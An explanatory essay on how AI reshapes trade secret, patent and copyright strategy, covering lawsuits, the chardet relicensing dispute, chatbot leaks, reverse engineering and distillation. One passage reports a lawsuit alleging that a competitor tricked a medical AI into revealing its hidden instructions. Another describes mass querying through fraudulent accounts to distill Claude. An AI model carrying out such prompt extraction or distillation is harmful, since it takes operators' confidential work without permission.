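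Lawsuits are a poor measure of how many inventions firms keep secret. A company that keeps its furnace schedule secret for 20 years never appears in these figures, and one that loses an engineer to a competitor may be counted more than once. The number of trade secret lawsuits could also rise because employees change jobs more often, files are easier to copy, or owners prefer the new federal law to state law. Intellectual property lawsuits of all kinds have become more common, rising from fewer than 3,000 a year in the mid-2000s to nearly 19,000 in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research.

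IPWatchdog's *Cornerstone Report Highlights Global Diversification in Patent Cases* (2026) says that advances in AI are driving the move to trade secrets, but Cornerstone Research puts more weight on older causes. In 2006 the Supreme Court made it harder for patent owners to get a court order stopping an infringer. Owners asked for such an order at the start of 2.3 percent of patent cases in 2005 and 0.7 percent in 2025. Since 2012 competitors have also been able to challenge patents before a patent office board, which is cheaper than going to court.

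That second cause has recently weakened. Squires took over deciding which challenges the board may hear, and Crouch reports that Squires has let almost none through and that competitors have largely stopped filing them. So patents became safer from the board in the same year that trade secret lawsuits rose 20 percent. If firms were choosing secrecy mainly to avoid the board, these lawsuits should eventually slow down. But it is too early to tell, because a lawsuit in 2025 usually concerns a secret the company chose to keep years earlier.

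A company can also lose a trade secret case by waiting too long to sue. In May 2026 the Federal Circuit threw out a $452 million trade secret verdict for the insulin pump maker Insulet. Federal law sets a three-year limit, and the judges held that Insulet should have known enough to sue its competitor EOFlow more than three years before it did.

### Code that customers can and cannot see

A software company can often choose how much of its code to reveal. If the program runs on the company's own servers, customers send in data and get back results without receiving the code. The company then depends little on copyright, so unless someone steals the code, it hardly matters in court whether an employee or an AI system wrote it. If customers install the program on their own computers, competitors can study it, and the company needs copyright to stop them from copying it.

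A dispute over chardet, a free program that detects a text file's character encoding, shows how AI can weaken copyright in published code. Mark Pilgrim wrote the original and released it under a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes on the same terms. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than a decade, published a complete rewrite he had made with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. He released it under a much looser licence that lets companies build it into products whose code they keep secret.

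Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because he knew the old code too well for the new version to count as independent. Programmers who want to avoid this objection use a "clean room", in which one team describes what the program does and another team that has never seen the code writes a new one. Blanchard conceded that he had not done this, but argued that a clean room is only a way to avoid copying and that he could show directly that he had not copied. Plagiarism-detection software measured at most about 1.3 percent similarity between any file in the new version and the previous release, compared with up to 80 percent between earlier releases.

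Since copyright covers expression and not ideas, Blanchard's measurement is good evidence against the charge that he copied the text. It is weaker evidence if the new version borrows the old one's structure, which a similarity score can miss. Chardet's public code was also probably in Claude's training data. If a court accepted the rewrite as new, it would have to decide who wrote it. Under the Copyright Office's view, Blanchard owns only what he contributed, so he may have little copyright to license, and companies could ignore even the few conditions he set.

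People wrote the original chardet, so its copyright was never in doubt, yet the new version lets companies avoid the original's licence. A company that sells installed software faces the same risk. Even if its employees wrote every line, a competitor can ask AI for a program that does the same job with different code.

Anthropic itself had to rely on copyright later that month. On 31 March 2026 it accidentally released a file that let anyone reconstruct Claude Code's source code, about half a million lines. Copies spread on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Anthropic sent copyright takedown notices. GitHub removed thousands of copies, including many that Anthropic then asked it to restore because the notice had been too broad. Anthropic's engineers had said publicly that Claude writes most of this code, so a recipient could have asked which lines had a human author. But GitHub acts on notices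 without deciding who wrote the work, so even a doubtful copyright claim can get copies removed for a while. Such a claim could not stop developers from using AI to rewrite the program in other programming languages.

Film studios and publishers cannot keep their main product secret, so they have more reason to keep people involved in making it. Netflix's 2025 guidance requires production partners to get written approval before they use AI to generate main characters, important visual elements or settings central to the story. That fits Döttling and colleagues' model, in which firms pay for human work to win legal protection. Netflix also has a motive besides copyright, because actors and writers object to being replaced.

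### What an AI developer blacked out

AI companies keep their training methods secret, much as TSMC does with its machine settings. Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that disclosure could speed up other developers.

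The redactions show that a company can consider its research methods valuable enough to withhold even from readers who want to check a safety claim, but they don't show that weak patents caused the secrecy. A patent on a training method would be as hard to enforce as one on a furnace schedule, so Anthropic would have good reason to hide such methods even if a named employee had invented every one. The redactions leave outsiders having to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't examine.

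### Taking the product apart

A secret is worth keeping only while competitors cannot discover it, and AI could make firms lose their secrets faster. DLA Piper's *AI shockwave to come in trade secret disputes* (2026) predicts that competitors will give AI systems patents, publications and product data and ask them to infer the undisclosed details. Better chemical analysis exposed dye recipes in much the same way in the nineteenth century. The prediction about AI is lawyers' opinion, and measurements so far show a more gradual change.

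The closest measurements to the furnace schedule come from Prein and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials*. They gave general-purpose language models the formula of a solid material and asked how to make it. The heating temperatures the models predicted were off by up to 126 °C on average. A specialised model, trained partly on recipes written by a language model, reduced the average error to 73 °C for one heating step and 98 °C for another. The correct answers came from scientific papers, so the models may do worse on methods companies have never published.

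A rough guess can save a competitor a lot of testing, even though an error of 100 degrees would ruin a turbine blade. Suppose a schedule has three settings, each with 60 possible values. A laboratory that tests 50 combinations a day would need almost 12 years to try all 216,000. If AI rules out two-thirds of the values for each setting, 8,000 combinations remain, and the laboratory needs 160 days. Engineers would not test every combination in either case, but the reductions from small clues about several settings multiply. A process with hundreds of steps, such as TSMC's, would remain much harder to work out.

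Software is easier to test because a computer can run the result immediately. In *LLM4Decompile*, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained language models to turn executable programs back into readable code. On short test programs, the recovered code ran correctly more than twice as often as code from Ghidra, a standard tool for this work. Commercial programs are far longer, but AI systems have improved a great deal since that study.

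### Competitors with the same tools

A competitor doesn't need to study the product if its own AI system reaches the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave dozens of language models open-ended requests and found that models from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers. Asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most compared it to a river or a weaver. Inventing a cooling schedule is a different kind of task, and a model that can run experiments may depend less on what it learned in training. But the study suggests that a company should not expect an original answer just because its AI system comes from a different supplier than its competitor's.

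Suppose five competitors each have a 5 percent chance per year of finding the schedule. If their chances are independent, the secret lasts about four years on average. If AI raises each competitor's chance to 20 percent, it lasts less than one year. But if all five use the same model, their chances are not independent, because they will tend to succeed or fail together. This helps a company whose engineers found the schedule by hand after the model had failed, but hurts a company that got the schedule from the model, since its own success is evidence that the others will succeed too.

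A company's own additions to the model, such as its log of failed schedules or a test furnace for checking answers, therefore matter more than the model. A competitor can buy a subscription in minutes but needs months or years to collect comparable data.

### Secrets typed into chatbots

Employees can also give away a secret by entering it into an AI tool when they ask for help. Cyberhaven, a company that sells software to prevent data leaks, reported in 2025 that about a third of the company data employees entered into AI tools was sensitive, up from about a tenth two years earlier. Cyberhaven profits from concern about leaks and decides what counts as sensitive, so the increase is more informative than the share itself.

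In January 2026, a federal judge in California rejected a claim in *Trinidad v. OpenAI* that OpenAI had misused the plaintiff's trade secrets. The judge ruled that the plaintiff had disclosed the secrets "to others under no obligation to protect" them by entering them into ChatGPT, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that she had used a consumer service whose terms promised no confidentiality, and that claiming ownership of the output did not help her case.

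Lawyers often cite a second ruling, *United States v. Heppner*, from a federal court in New York in February 2026. A fraud defendant had used a public chatbot to prepare material about his defence, and the judge held that the exchanges were not confidential because the provider had no duty to keep them secret. The ruling concerned attorney-client privilege, so it does not bind a judge in a trade secret case. But the reasoning still applies fairly well, because trade secret law also asks whether the recipient had to keep the information confidential.

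Neither ruling means that a company loses protection for its secrets whenever it uses AI. Ropes & Gray expects protection to survive if the system runs on the company's own computers, or if the contract bars the provider from training on the data, restricts who may read it and requires deletion on request. According to Bloomberg Government, many companies have already moved to private AI systems and banned public ones, after employees at Samsung and elsewhere reportedly entered confidential information into chatbots. These measures make secrecy more expensive, which matters most to small firms.

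A company can lose trade secret protection through a disclosure that no competitor ever saw. Suppose an engineer pastes the furnace schedule into a free chatbot to turn it into a table. Probably no competitor sees it. Two years later another employee takes the schedule to a competitor, and the company sues. The competitor's lawyers demand the company's chatbot records, find the table, and argue that the schedule stopped being a secret on the day the engineer pasted it. The employee who took it could then escape liability. A judge might still find that the company had taken reasonable care if it had banned such tools and trained its staff, but the early rulings offer little support for this defense. DLA Piper expects fights over such records to become common, including records of what employees did on their personal devices.

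### Learning from a model's answers

A firm that sells access to an AI system can keep the code hidden on a server, but customers still see the system's answers. If the coating company built an AI system that recommends furnace schedules and sold access to it, a competitor could subscribe, ask 10,000 questions and train its own system on the answers, which AI developers call distillation. The competitor would never see the company's code or log of failures, but its own system would learn much of what they contain.

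Distillation already happens on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results. Anthropic has an interest in portraying its competitors as copyists, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the models improved. But it shows that competitors thought Claude's answers were worth considerable effort to obtain.

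The law on using a company's AI answers to train a competing model is unsettled. A company that sells answers discloses them to its customers, so it can hardly call each answer a secret. Its contract can forbid customers to train competing models, but the contract does not bind someone who gets the answers from a customer. Trade secret law might help if the competitor used false accounts, because deception is an improper way to obtain a secret. However, according to Bloomberg Government, a federal appeals court said in 2024 that automatically collecting information online may be "perfectly legitimate" in some cases.

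Competitors can also try to extract the hidden instructions that a company gives its AI system. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025 for allegedly tricking the system into revealing its instructions. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it an open question whether such instructions are trade secrets when a clever user can get the system to reveal them. A court could compare extracting them to breaking a weak lock to get a document, or to examining a product's features, which any buyer may do.

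The company can slow distillation by limiting how many questions each customer may ask, watching for unusual patterns and leaving out explanations. These measures all make the product worse for honest customers. A company that uses its system only in its own factory avoids the problem, which gives manufacturers another reason to keep AI-designed processes to themselves instead of selling them.

### If any AI user could find it

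AI could end legal protection even for secrets that nobody has stolen or disclosed, by making them readily ascertainable. The trade secrets lawyer John Marsh told Bloomberg Government that customer lists are "on borrowed time", and wondered how soon AI will be able to work out Coca-Cola's recipe from the ingredients on the can. Another lawyer, Avery Williams, said in March 2026 that he would be surprised if courts did not begin to answer such questions within six months. No ruling since appears to have settled how much AI help a court should assume when deciding whether a secret is readily ascertainable.

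Williams distinguishes a person working in a basement with a public AI tool from a team of scientists with a model adapted to the problem. Information is hard to call a secret if the person in the basement can find it, but it may still be one if only the team can. This distinction seems sensible because legal protection depends on how easy the information is to get. But the line will move every year as public tools become able to do what used to take a team.

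Courts would also have to decide the date on which the information must have been hard to find. If an employee steals a schedule for a competitor in 2026 and the trial takes place in 2029, an AI model available by then may produce the schedule in seconds. The competitor still gained three years from the theft, and the owner should be able to recover for those years even if the secret has since become worthless.

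Hindsight also makes such demonstrations unreliable. A lawyer who knows that the answer involves a pause in the cooling can keep rewording the request until the model produces one. A fair test would use a model that was available at the time of the theft, with requests written by an engineer who has not seen the secret, and would report every attempt. It should also account for the work of checking the model's answers. If the model lists twelve schedules and only one works, the competitor does not yet know the schedule and still has to ruin some blades to find it.

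The same tools may also make the schedule too obvious to patent. The company could then neither patent it nor sue someone who takes it, but might still benefit from being first.

### The price of a doubtful inventor

Buyers and investors have to price these doubts before any court resolves them. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that they should price uncertainty about who invented something as a separate risk. No published figures appear to show how much buyers actually deduct for it. The nearest measurement is the fall in prices for AI art projects after an American court refused to protect such art.

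Suppose a buyer thinks the turbine coating is worth $20 million with a valid patent and $5 million without one. If the buyer estimates that the patent has an 80 percent chance of surviving a lawsuit, the coating is worth $17 million. If the buyer then learns that AI proposed the composition and lowers the estimate to 65 percent, the coating is worth $14.75 million, which costs the seller $2.25 million.

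The buyer could instead demand a higher return on the whole company to allow for the risk, but that would also lower the value of the furnace schedule, which is a trade secret and needs no inventor. Pricing the risk separately confines the deduction to the patent and shows how much the seller could gain from better records. If the seller has records from the time showing that an engineer chose the composition and why, the buyer may restore most of the $2.25 million.

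Sellers know more than buyers about what the AI did. A buyer can therefore ask the seller to guarantee in the contract that the named inventors are the real ones, and hold back part of the price in case they are not. But such guarantees often last only a year or two, while a competitor may not challenge the patent until the coating has been on sale for ten years. A buyer who accepts a guarantee of that length still carries most of the risk and should pay less than $17 million.
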